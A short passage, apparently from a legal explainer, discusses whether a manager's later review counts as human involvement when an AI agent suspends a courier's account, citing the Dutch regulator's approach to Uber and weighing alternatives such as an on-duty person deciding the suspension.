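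If the agent suspends the courier at 14:00 while it waits for an answer, the manager's review, however careful, can't count as human involvement in the suspension, which began five and a half hours earlier. Under the Dutch regulator's approach to Uber, that suspension could be a separate automated decision, though a court might consider one lost afternoon too minor to count. The shop could leave the account open until the manager answers, but a courier who really was stealing could then take more parcels that afternoon. Alternatively, someone on duty could decide on the suspension at once and leave the decision on permanent closure to the manager.
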